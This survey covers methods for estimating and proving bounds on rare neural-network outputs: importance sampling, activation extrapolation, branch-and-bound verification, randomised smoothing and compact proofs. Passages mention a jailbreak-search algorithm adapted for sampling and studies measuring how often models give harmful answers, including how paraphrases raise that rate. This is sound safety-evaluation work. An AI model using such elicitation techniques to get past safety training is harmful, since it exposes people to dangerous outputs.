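In 2024 two ARC researchers tried to estimate how often small trained language models give particular outputs that are too rare to sample. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared four methods on this problem. (This is Gabriel Wu, who later wrote the thesis on deduction–projection estimators.)

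### Why relative error matters

The useful measure of error for a rare output is the error relative to its true probability. A guess of zero has a tiny absolute error whether the true probability is 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹, but its relative error is always 100%. The difference between those two probabilities matters at scale. ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026). At that volume, a failure on one message in a million would happen about 2,500 times a day, and a failure on one in a billion would happen two or three times.

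Wu and Hilton therefore used a score that depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate g:

p/g − ln(p/g) − 1.

Lower scores are better. A correct estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, one that is ten times too low scores 6.7, and an estimate of zero scores infinity. Since several methods often return zero, the researchers replaced each estimate g with a·g^c + b before scoring. They chose a, b and c separately for each method and input distribution to minimize the score, and scored each target using constants fitted to the other targets.

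### The test problem

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a number, called a logit, for each possible next token. Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, trained on web text and Python code. Each model always outputs the token with the highest logit, so only the input is random.

They defined eight input distributions, each drawing its tokens independently. One produces hexadecimal strings, another Spanish words, and another Python tokens that end with a colon. For each model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs (2³²) and recorded how often the model produced each token. They then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The lowest of these reference probabilities are imprecise. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ comes up only about four times in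 4.3 billion runs, which gives a relative error of about 48%, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*.

Each method could run the model up to 65,536 (2¹⁶) times. In that many runs, plain sampling would produce even the most common target less than once on average, so the comparison used the best constant guess instead of plain sampling.

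### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution Q that makes the target more common. Each input x that produces the target counts as P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1, where P(x) is its original probability. The average has the correct expectation as long as Q can produce every input that leads to the target.

Suppose the target has probability 10⁻⁶, and Q makes every input that produces it 100,000 times as likely. One run in ten hits the target, and each hit gets a weight of 10⁻⁵. About 900 runs give a relative error of 10%, whereas plain sampling needs about a hundred million. But if Q raises the probability of only half of those inputs and makes the rest even rarer, most estimates will be near 5 × 10⁻⁷, and nothing in the sample will show that half the probability is missing.

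Wu and Hilton's Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) builds Q one token position at a time:

1. Run a batch of inputs drawn from the current Q, which starts out as the original distribution.
2. For each position and each possible token, use the gradient of the target's logit to estimate how much that token would raise the logit on average. Call this s.
3. Set the token's new probability in proportion to its original probability times e^(s/T), where the constant T controls how strongly Q favours helpful tokens.
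4. Repeat with the new Q, smoothing s over the batches, and average the estimates from all of them.

This treats each token's effect as separate. It can miss a target that appears only when, for example, the last two tokens match.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can find such combinations because it weights whole inputs by e^(M(x)/T), where M(x) is the target's logit on input x. MHIS can't sample directly from the resulting distribution, so it takes a random walk through possible inputs. At each step, it picks a position at random and uses the gradient to propose a replacement token. It then accepts or rejects the change with a probability that makes the walk visit inputs in the right proportions. The estimate uses the inputs visited after an initial settling period. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from an algorithm that searches for jailbreaks, which are prompts that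 get around a model's safety training.

### Activation extrapolation

An importance-sampling estimate is zero if the search never finds an input that produces the target. Activation extrapolation doesn't need such an input, because it runs the model on ordinary random inputs, fits a distribution to the internal values or logits, and calculates the target's probability under that distribution.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the 512 numbers that the model's last matrix turns into logits:

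1. Record these numbers for n random inputs, and change coordinates so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1.
2. Find the shortest vector in the new coordinates that makes the model output the target. If the numbers were jointly Gaussian, this would be their most likely value given that output.
3. Split each recorded vector into a part *a* along that direction and a remainder *b*.
4. Presume that *a* and *b* are independent, pair every *a* with every *b*, and find the fraction of the n² combinations that produce the target.

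With n = 65,536 there are about 4.3 billion combinations, as many as the runs used to compute the reference values. Sorting the values of *a* lets us count the successful combinations without checking each one. QLD can detect targets that never appeared in the sample because an unusual *a* and an unusual *b* may each appear there even if no single input produced both. But *a* and *b* are only uncorrelated, so they can still depend on each other.

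Gaussian Logit Difference, a simple baseline, treats the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit as Gaussian and calculates the probability that the gap closes. Wu and Hilton instead used a similar formula with four constants fitted to the reference probabilities.

### Importance sampling came first

Both importance-sampling methods beat QLD, and QLD beat Gaussian Logit Difference, which was barely better than the best constant guess. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models are less linear and depend more on combinations of tokens. The results also varied by input distribution. For example, ITGIS did much better on Spanish words and MHIS on hexadecimal strings.

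This ranking relied on adjusting the estimates before scoring them, which requires the true probabilities that the methods are supposed to find. Parulekar and Liu reran the benchmark without the adjustment, using a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero. The importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest targets, while QLD tended to overestimate, especially for those targets. Parulekar and Liu's own new method beat all the others on the one- and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model when the score penalized over- and underestimates about equally. QLD did better when the score penalized underestimates much more heavily. Someone auditing a model for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer the method that errs on the high side.

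Importance sampling is not mechanistic because, although it uses gradients to choose inputs, its estimate comes entirely from those that produce the rare output. Wu and Hilton describe QLD as an early proof of concept for deductive estimation. Wu and colleagues write that the 2024 paper studied both mechanistic and non-mechanistic methods, presumably counting activation extrapolation as mechanistic. By Mike Winer's stricter rule, neither extrapolation method is mechanistic, because both assume that unseen activations follow a distribution fitted to sampled ones.

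Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation even though importance sampling performed better. Importance sampling fails when it is infeasible to search for the inputs that produce the rare output. For example, searching for an input that produces a chosen SHA-256 output is infeasible, but the presumption of independence immediately gives an estimate of that output's probability. Wu and Hilton also want to train models to have lower estimated failure probabilities. With importance sampling, this means finding inputs that cause failures and training on them, as in ordinary adversarial training. Training to lower an extrapolated estimate could reduce failures that no search has found.

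### Gaussian approximations in the tail

A distribution can be almost exactly Gaussian near its mean but very different from a Gaussian in its tails. For example, the sum of the squares of 200 independent standard Gaussians has mean 200 and standard deviation 20. The table gives the probability that this sum exceeds its mean by various amounts.

| Standard deviations above the mean | True probability | Gaussian approximation | Corrected for the third cumulant |
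|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.158 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| 3 | 0.0028 | 0.0013 | 0.0025 |
| 5 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁹ |

The Gaussian approximation is very accurate at one standard deviation above the mean, but about 20 times too low at five and about 150 times too low at six. It is too high in the lower tail: the sum falls more than five standard deviations below its mean with probability 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the approximation gives about 900 times that.

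The central limit theorem doesn't prevent this, because it concerns absolute differences. Here the Gaussian and true probabilities never differ by more than about 0.013. A difference of that size is small for a probability near one half, but it is more than 2,000 times the true probability at five standard deviations. The relative error keeps growing further out, because the Gaussian tail shrinks like e^(−t²/2) while the upper tail of this sum shrinks only about exponentially.

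Correcting for the third cumulant removes most of the error at three standard deviations but leaves the estimate too low by a factor of four at five. The same correction gives a negative probability at five standard deviations below the mean.

### Rare events in random networks

Wu and colleagues tested cumulant propagation on rare events in random networks with width 256 and four hidden layers. They replaced the last ReLU with a threshold function that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. The factorised algorithm, tracking cumulants up to third order, used about as many operations as N = 5,695 sampled runs. They tested 205 sets of random weights and grouped the results by true probability. For each group, they divided the root mean square error by the root mean square probability.

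For probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N, or about two in a million, the algorithm's relative error was under 30%. Sampling with the same amount of compute would have a relative error of about 1,000%, and reaching 30% would take more than six million runs. The algorithm continued to beat every baseline until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N, or around 2 × 10⁻⁸.

This result is purely experimental, because the theorems on cumulant propagation don't cover threshold functions.

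### Heavier tails in trained transformers

The activations of trained transformers are further from Gaussian, partly because a few coordinates vary far more than the rest. Parulekar and Liu therefore modelled each coordinate with a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails. In their tuning experiments, Gaussian versions had a median loss about five times that of the Student-t versions.

The method, GA-AMLS, uses multilevel splitting, which turns one tiny probability into a product of larger ones. For example, a probability of 10⁻⁹ is the chance of passing nine successive stages that each let through one candidate in ten. The method starts with a population of activations drawn from the fitted distribution and scores each by how far the target's logit is above or below the highest other logit. It sets a threshold to discard the lowest scorers, copies the survivors, and moves the copies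 by a random walk that never lets their scores fall below the threshold. It then raises the threshold and repeats until the target's logit is the highest. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survived each stage.

The result is a probability under the fitted distribution, which may differ from the model's real distribution. On hexadecimal inputs, a poor fit in the tails led to some severe underestimates. The random walk can also reach activations that no input would produce. Parulekar and Liu tested only the same small transformers, so nobody knows yet whether the method works on large ones.

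### Forecasting from the largest observed values

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from observed behaviour without modelling how the network produces it. For a fixed query, the elicitation probability p is the chance that a randomly drawn response shows a particular behaviour. The researchers measure p for a limited set of test queries and forecast the largest value it will reach among many more.

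The researchers convert each p to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that at high scores the logarithm of the fraction of queries above ψ is roughly linear in ψ. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. The line implies that −ln p for the worst query shrinks as a power of the number of queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has p = 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the worst of 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the worst of 100,000.

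Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. They also forecast how often p would exceed a threshold that few or none of the test queries had crossed, with an average error of about 0.8 orders of magnitude. A normal distribution fitted to all the scores was off by 3.3 to 4.0 orders of magnitude, because a fit to typical queries predicts extreme ones poorly.

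The method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and the researchers tested the method only up to a thousandfold increase in scale. The ten highest scores also can't reveal a failure that occurs only on some rare input absent from the test set.

### Larger models in 2026

Importance sampling now works on much larger models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied it to five models, including Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. For a fixed prompt, the paper estimated the probability that a randomly drawn response is harmful. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next token. With 10,000 random responses per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

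The researchers made harmful responses more common by adding a vector, computed from the average difference between unsafe and safe examples, to the model's activations. They sampled from this altered model and reweighted each response by its probability under the original. To keep the weights from varying too much, they could blend the two models' predictions or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

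Small changes in a request's wording had large effects on the estimated probability of a harmful response. For one request to the model Phi-4, a harmless-looking paraphrase raised the estimate from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³. However, the reference estimates used only 10,000 samples per request, which is far too few to confirm a probability near 5 × 10⁻¹². The estimates also depend on another language model to judge which responses are harmful, so its mistakes affect them.

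Liu and colleagues sample only from the original model, but change how they divide up the computation. Their method extends many weighted partial responses at once. At intervals, it uses the model's internal activations to group the responses by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event. It then copies responses in promising groups and drops some from the others, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. They prove that the estimate has the correct expectation for any choice of groups, but a poor choice increases the variance. An estimate with the correct expectation can still be zero nearly every time. For example, a method that returns 10⁻³ once in a thousand attempts and zero otherwise has an expectation of 10⁻⁶.

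### No proven upper bound

None of these methods proves an upper bound on how often a trained model fails. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

Some of the sampling methods do support a lower bound. By Markov's inequality, an estimate that is never negative and has the correct expectation will be 20 or more times the true probability at most 5% of the time. An estimate of 10⁻⁶ therefore gives 95% confidence that the true probability is at least 5 × 10⁻⁸. It doesn't give a matching upper bound, because failures that the search misses add nothing to the estimate. Extrapolated estimates don't support even the lower bound, because their expectation can be too high or too low.

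Plain sampling came last in Wu and Hilton's comparison, but it does give an upper bound. If none of 65,536 runs produces the target, then by the rule of three, its probability is below about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence. But every target in their benchmark had a probability of at most 10⁻⁵, so this bound could not have told them apart.

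## Proven bounds on output probabilities

Probabilistic verification aims for a proof rather than an estimate or a confidence level. Given a network, a property of its output and a formula for the input distribution, it produces two numbers, L and U, and a proof that the probability of the property lies between them. If the property is a failure, U is a proven upper bound on the probability of failure.

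Such bounds can also support claims that combine several probabilities. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) considers a fairness condition that compares a network's approval rates for disadvantaged and advantaged applicants. A common version requires the first rate to be at least 0.8 times the second. Suppose the first rate is proven to be between 0.30 and 0.34, and the second between 0.35 and 0.37. The ratio is then at least 0.30/0.37, or about 0.81, so the network meets the condition even though neither rate is known exactly.

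### From a range of inputs to a range of outputs

The basic step is to bound the output over a box of inputs, meaning a range for each input. Interval arithmetic does this by passing ranges through the network. A weighted sum is largest when each input with a positive weight is at the top of its range and each input with a negative weight is at the bottom. ReLU never decreases, so it turns the range from l to u into the range from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u).

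The resulting bounds are always true but often loose. In the earlier three-neuron network, a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x) and the output is ReLU(a + b − 1), which equals ReLU(|x| − 1). If x is between −1.5 and 1.5, then a and b are each between 0 and 1.5, so interval arithmetic bounds the output by 2. The true maximum is 0.5, because a and b are never both positive. Interval arithmetic keeps only a separate range for each neuron, so its bound allows for a and b both being 1.5 at once.

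Linear bound propagation reduces this problem by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the input instead of fixed numbers. The best-known version is CROWN, from 2018. If a neuron's input y can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the straight line between the ends of the ReLU curve lies above the curve:

ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l).

Any line αy with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below ReLU(y). For x between −1.5 and 1.5, the upper lines are a ≤ 0.5x + 0.75 and b ≤ −0.5x + 0.75. Adding them cancels x and gives a + b ≤ 1.5, so the output is at most 0.5, which is its true maximum. In deeper networks the bounds are usually loose, but less so when the box is small. If y can't change sign within the box, ReLU is linear there and needs no approximation.

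### Adding up probabilities

Branch and bound turns these output ranges into bounds on a probability. It starts with L = 0, U = 1 and a single region that contains every input, then repeats four steps:

1. Pick an undecided region, usually the one with the largest probability.
2. Bound the network's output over that region.
3. If the property holds everywhere in the region, add the region's probability to L. If it holds nowhere, subtract the region's probability from U.
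4. Otherwise, split the region and return the pieces to the list.

The gap between L and U is always the total probability of the undecided regions, so we can stop at any time and still have valid bounds.

Suppose x is standard Gaussian and we want the probability that ReLU(|x| − 1) is above 1. Cutting the line at ±1.5 and ±2.5 gives five regions. In the middle region the output is at most 0.5, so it is never above 1. Beyond ±2.5 the output is at least 1.5, so it is always above 1. Between 1.5 and 2.5 the output ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, which leaves that region and its mirror image undecided. The probability we want is therefore at least the probability that |x| exceeds 2.5, which is 0.012, and at most the probability that |x| exceeds 1.5, which is 0.134.

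Adding cuts at ±2 resolves the remaining cases. The output is at most 1 from 1.5 to 2 and above 1 beyond 2. Only the points ±2 are still undecided, and they have probability zero, so both bounds become 0.0455.

Halving the undecided regions happened to land exactly on the boundary. If the event were "output above 0.9", the boundary would be at ±1.9 and repeated halving would never land exactly on it. Each round would still halve the width of the undecided regions, so ten rounds would narrow the gap between the bounds by a factor of about a thousand. Sampling would need about a million times as many runs for the same improvement.

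### Why extra inputs are expensive

This advantage disappears quickly as the number of inputs grows. Suppose the event is that the sum of n independent standard Gaussians is positive, which has probability 1/2 by symmetry. If we cut every input at zero, we get 2ⁿ boxes, but the sign of the sum is certain in only two of them, the one where every input is positive and the one where every input is negative. For n = 10, checking all 1,024 boxes proves only that the probability is between about 0.001 and 0.999.

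With n inputs, the boundary between success and failure is a surface with n − 1 dimensions. Covering it takes about 1/hⁿ⁻¹ boxes of width h, and their total probability is roughly proportional to h. Narrowing the gap between the bounds by a factor of ten therefore takes about 10ⁿ⁻¹ times as many boxes, while reducing sampling error by the same factor takes 100 times as many samples. With more than three inputs, the computation needed for the proof grows faster than the computation needed for sampling.

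This estimate assumes that every input matters everywhere along the boundary. If the output hardly depends on some inputs, a good algorithm can avoid splitting them. But no choice of splits is likely to work well for every network, because finding the exact probability is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

### Networks with one to nine inputs

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, is a common test case. It consists of 45 small networks, each with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. Boetius and colleagues bounded how often three of these networks violate a standard safety property when the inputs are uniformly distributed. Their program ran on a desktop computer without a graphics processor. An older method, run on more powerful hardware, provides the exact violation probabilities.

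| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact value | Time for exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₄,₃ | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| N₄,₉ | 0.00–3.31% | 0.00–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| N₅,₈ | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

For the first network, 360 times as much computation narrowed the gap by a factor of 4.4, as the boundary argument predicts (360^(1/4) ≈ 4.4). The gaps for the other two networks shrank faster, especially for the second, where violations are rarest.

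Sampling would take far less computation. About 15,000 runs would give a 99.9% confidence interval as narrow as the first network's one-hour bounds, and a computer can do that many runs of such a small network in a fraction of a second. But the bounds are guaranteed to contain the true probability, which a confidence interval can miss. If the gap between the first network's bounds kept shrinking at the same rate, it would take about 10¹⁵ hours to reach one in a million.

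Boetius and colleagues also tested how running time grows with the number of input variables. The networks predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the task is to verify the fairness condition with respect to sex. There are two possible inputs with one variable, 38,000 with four and 2.4 billion with eight. With up to three variables, running the network on every possible input was faster than branch and bound. Branch and bound handled seven variables in under 30 minutes but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight, although the network had only ten hidden neurons.

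Network size mattered much less in this test. With four variables, the running time hardly changed for networks with up to 10,000 neurons in one layer or ten layers of ten neurons each. The researchers caution that larger networks were no better at this task, so their boundaries may have been no more complicated. A task that needs a large network could be much harder to verify.

Choosing well where to cut a region can save a lot of computation. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs the network on sample inputs to see roughly where the boundary lies, then fits a regression tree to divide the region into boxes that follow the boundary. Because CROWN still checks every box, the bounds hold even if the samples are unlucky, though the computation may take longer.

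On nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs, this method produced gaps of 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points in 47 to 386 seconds on a graphics processor. The narrowest gap was for the network that Li and colleagues used to tune the method. A basic branch and bound, which always halves the longest side of a box, didn't finish within two hours on any of the nine. That comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because branch and bound has valid bounds even when it doesn't finish. In another test, on networks with tanh activations, the researchers compared the bounds each method reached within half an hour, and the new method's gaps were 1.1 to 6.3 times narrower.

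The bounds were much weaker for a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and five hidden layers of 20 neurons. The upper and lower bounds were 8 to 65 percentage points apart after 13 to 34 seconds. The method had stopped splitting any box with a probability below 0.001, so at least 650 undecided boxes remained when the gap was 65 points. Splitting them further would have tightened the bounds but taken longer.

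### Splitting neurons instead of inputs

An image has hundreds or thousands of inputs, far too many to split one by one, so the alternative is to split on whether a neuron's input is positive or negative. Once the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed, the network is linear. In the three-neuron network, these splits cut the line at 0 and ±1. For x > 1 the output is x − 1, so the event is x > 2, and the Gaussian formula gives its probability. The method doesn't have to search for the boundary at ±2.

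*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) applies this idea to probabilities. It doesn't need to split every neuron, because linear bounds can cover the rest. For example, if a·x + b is a proven lower bound on the output and x is standard Gaussian, the output is positive with probability at least Φ(b/‖a‖), where ‖a‖ is the length of the vector a. An older method, PROVEN, uses only such bounds. Splitting neurons makes the bounds tighter, and the process must end because the network has finitely many neurons, but the number of sign patterns can double with every split.

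The experiments test only whether the network keeps its answer with probability at least 0.95 when a little Gaussian noise is added to one correctly classified input. The table shows how often each method settled this within two minutes. For neuron splitting, it gives the result for the better of two ways to choose the next neuron to split.

| Test | Inputs | No splitting (PROVEN) | Splitting inputs | Splitting neurons |
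|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| SafeNLP | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99.8% |
| Handwritten digits, 6 layers of 256 neurons | 784 | 23% | 23% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 57% |

Splitting inputs worked better with five inputs, and splitting neurons worked better with thirty or more. But the question is much easier than finding a failure rate over all images, because the noise is small enough that many neurons never change sign, and the bounds only have to show whether the probability is above or below 0.95.

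The results in the last column are also not quite proofs. Each sign pattern confines the input to a region with many slanted sides, and the probability of such a region generally has no simple formula. Wang and Tsiotras estimated these probabilities by Monte Carlo sampling, with a final confidence that was nearly always above 99.99%. Plain sampling can reach the same confidence with few samples. If 180 noisy copies of the input are all classified correctly, we can be 99.99% confident that the probability of correct classification is at least 0.95. The method's soundness theorem assumes exact probabilities, so the method would offer more than sampling if someone could compute them exactly or bound them.

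In *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis*, Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) give up certainty to get tighter bounds. Their linear bounds hold with high probability instead of always. With at least 99% confidence, they certified that networks tolerate input changes up to 3.31 times as large as those certified by related methods.

### Input distributions and rounding errors

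Methods that split inputs need an exact formula for the probability of a box. If the inputs are independent, this is the product of the probabilities of the separate ranges. Boetius and colleagues can also use mixtures of such distributions and Bayesian networks, which build a joint distribution from simple conditional ones. For correlated Gaussian inputs, they start with independent Gaussians and add a linear layer in front of the network to correlate them. In principle, a generative network could be added in the same way, but one that produces images from hundreds of random numbers would have far too many inputs to split.

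Gaussian inputs have no upper or lower limit, which makes them difficult for some methods. Boetius and colleagues allow boxes that extend to infinity. Li and colleagues start from a finite box containing more than 99.999% of the probability and count everything outside it as undecided in their formulas for L and U. Wang and Tsiotras truncate the Gaussian in their experiments to a ball containing 99.7% of the probability. A bound for the full Gaussian would have to count the other 0.3% as undecided, so it could never show that a failure probability is below 0.3%.

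The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Boetius and colleagues say a practical tool must account for rounding errors, and acknowledge that theirs could but does not. If rounding makes the computed lower bound on an output slightly too high, the program can wrongly count a box as decided. Rounding can also make the total probability wrong, because in 32-bit arithmetic, adding a probability of 10⁻⁸ to a total near 1 leaves the total unchanged.

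The standard remedy for rounding error is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which loosens the bounds slightly but keeps them true. The deployed network also rounds its own calculations, so it isn't exactly the function in the proof. These errors hardly matter for a bound of 1.75%, but they could invalidate a claim that the network fails on fewer than one in a billion inputs.

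### Proven errors for Gaussian approximations

Another way to get a proof is to approximate the output distribution and bound the approximation error. *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (2024) approximates it with mixtures of Gaussians and measures the error by the 2-Wasserstein distance. This is the root mean square distance between paired draws from the two distributions, with the pairing chosen to make it as small as possible. If this distance is at most w, the means of the two distributions differ by at most w.

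The proof bounds the error layer by layer. By the triangle inequality, the error after a layer is at most the error before it, multiplied by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch distances, plus any new approximation error. Part of the new error comes from merging the mixture into fewer Gaussians to keep it manageable, and the method bounds that part by solving a linear program. In this work, the weights are random and the input is fixed, so the bound concerns a population of networks. The same triangle inequality argument applies to random inputs and fixed weights.

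The three-neuron network shows how loose such a bound can be. Covariance propagation replaces |x| − 1 with a Gaussian and estimates the average output as 0.153, when the true value is 0.167. The 2-Wasserstein distance between |x| − 1 and that Gaussian is about 0.17, and ReLU can't increase that distance. The estimate is therefore off by at most about 0.17, which is more than ten times the actual error and proves only that the average output is between 0 and about 0.32.

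Depth makes the bound much looser. In the wide random networks of the earlier sections, with weight variance 2/n, one weight matrix can stretch some distances by a factor of about 2.8. Over eight layers, the bound could therefore multiply an early error by about 4,000, although a typical error would grow far less.

A small Wasserstein distance also gives little information about rare failures. Moving a probability of 10⁻⁴ by one unit adds only 0.01 to the distance. So even with a proven distance of 0.01, one output in ten thousand could be one unit higher than in the approximation.

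### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify that small changes to an input won't change a classifier's answer. It works for much larger networks than the methods above, but it certifies a smoothed classifier g instead of the original network f. The smoothed classifier returns the class that f is most likely to choose when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the input.

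Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for g. If f chooses some class with probability p > 1/2 on noisy copies of x, then g gives the same answer for every input within a distance

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The reason is that moving the input by a distance d can reduce p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) at worst, which stays above 1/2 as long as d is less than R. The worst case is a network whose boundary is a flat plane perpendicular to the move. With p = 0.95 and σ = 0.5, R is 0.82.

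The formula is a theorem, but using it requires estimating p, which is an average over noise. The usual procedure runs f on many noisy copies of x and uses a lower confidence limit for p, so each certificate has a small chance α of being wrong. The number of copies also limits the radius. If f gives the same answer on all of 100,000 noisy copies and α is 0.001, the lower limit on p is 0.99993 and R is 3.8σ. A million copies would only raise R to about 4.3σ.

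Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of ImageNet test photographs against any change with length below 0.5, when no other certified method was practical at ImageNet's scale. A change of length 0.5 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image alters each value by only about a third of one brightness level out of 255. Symmetric noise can only certify a ball around the input, but *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes versions of the method with asymmetric noise that certify other shapes.

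The certificate applies only to g. Without the noise, f may give a different answer, even at x. The certificate also doesn't show that g's answer is correct. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the same procedure to certify misleading inputs, where g gives the wrong answer throughout the surrounding ball.

The probability p is the same kind of quantity that Wang and Tsiotras try to bound from the weights. For a two-class classifier, a proof that p is at least 0.95 under the full Gaussian noise would certify a radius of 1.64σ with no chance of sampling error. The certificate would still be for g, and anyone using g would have to estimate its answers by sampling unless they had a similar proof for each input.

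## Compact proofs from mechanistic explanations

Methods that split the input space don't require understanding how a network solves its task, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of input variables. Someone who understands how the network works may be able to cover many inputs with a single check. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, a project that ARC funded. They reverse-engineered the networks' weights into algorithms that people can understand, which is called mechanistic interpretability, and turned the resulting explanations into proofs.

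### What the proof consists of

The aim is to find a number b and prove that the model's expected accuracy is at least b. One part of the proof is a theorem that a particular program, given the weights of any model with the right architecture, never outputs more than that model's true accuracy. The other part is a record of running the program on the model in question, with output b. The theorem is short compared with this record, so the researchers measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. They measure its tightness by dividing b by the true accuracy.

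A compact proof gives a useful bound on a model's accuracy with far less computation than running the model on every possible input. Running it on every input gives the exact accuracy, but this is only feasible for very small input spaces. A program that always outputs 0 takes almost no computation, and its bound is true but useless.

The explanation guides the design of the program, but the theorem doesn't assume that the explanation is correct. If the explanation is wrong, the bound will probably be low but still valid. ARC's matching sampling principle is less strict, because it lets an estimator rely on advice that it can't check. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, and Gross and colleagues leave rounding errors to future work.

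### Finding the largest number in a list

The task, Max-of-K, is to output the largest number in a list of K whole numbers from 0 to 63. Gross and colleagues mainly used K = 4, which gives 64⁴, or about 17 million, equally likely lists. They trained 151 transformers from different random starting points. Each transformer had one attention head, no MLP layer and about 8,300 parameters. The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92%.

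An attention head computes a score for each number in the list, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and outputs a weighted average of contributions from the numbers. In these models, a number's score depends almost entirely on its size. Increasing a number by 1 raises its score by about 1.24, which multiplies its weight by e^1.24, or about 3.4. For the list 3, 50, 20, 49, about 77% of the weight therefore goes to 50 and nearly all the rest to 49.

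The researchers divided the model into three parts. The QK circuit computes the scores. The OV circuit determines how each number contributes to the output logits. It mostly copies the number, so the model outputs the one with the most weight. A direct path carries the last number in the list around the attention head, but has little effect. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one list in 7,000 consists entirely of numbers that small.

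### Three proofs of accuracy

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every list | nothing | 2⁴⁷ (1.4 × 10¹⁴) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | the division into three parts | 2²⁵ (3.4 × 10⁷) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | also that attention depends mainly on size | 2²¹ (2.1 × 10⁶) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified scores and direct path | also that the scores follow one main pattern | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

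The cubic proof works because the attention head takes a weighted average. In the list 10, 30, 40, 25, both 10 and 30 pull the average away from 40, but together they can't affect the output more badly than two copies of the worse one would. So if the model is right on 40, 10, 10, 25 and 40, 30, 30, 25, with the first three numbers in any order, it is also right on the original list. The proof therefore only has to consider the largest number, the last number and one other, about 64³ combinations in total. It also assumes the least favourable order instead of checking each one, and it computes the three parts of the model once and reuses the results. Together these steps reduce the computation by a factor of about four million and weaken the bound by less than five percentage points.

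The sub-cubic proof avoids going through every combination of three numbers. A number far below the largest gets so little weight that its exact value hardly matters. The proof therefore sets a gap, typically between 1 and 5, and treats every number at least that far below the largest as if it were the most harmful of them. It counts a list as wrong if another number is too close to the largest, which was the case for about 6.9% of lists in the model the researchers studied most closely. Finding good gaps can take longer than checking every list, but the length of a proof includes only the work of checking the proof.

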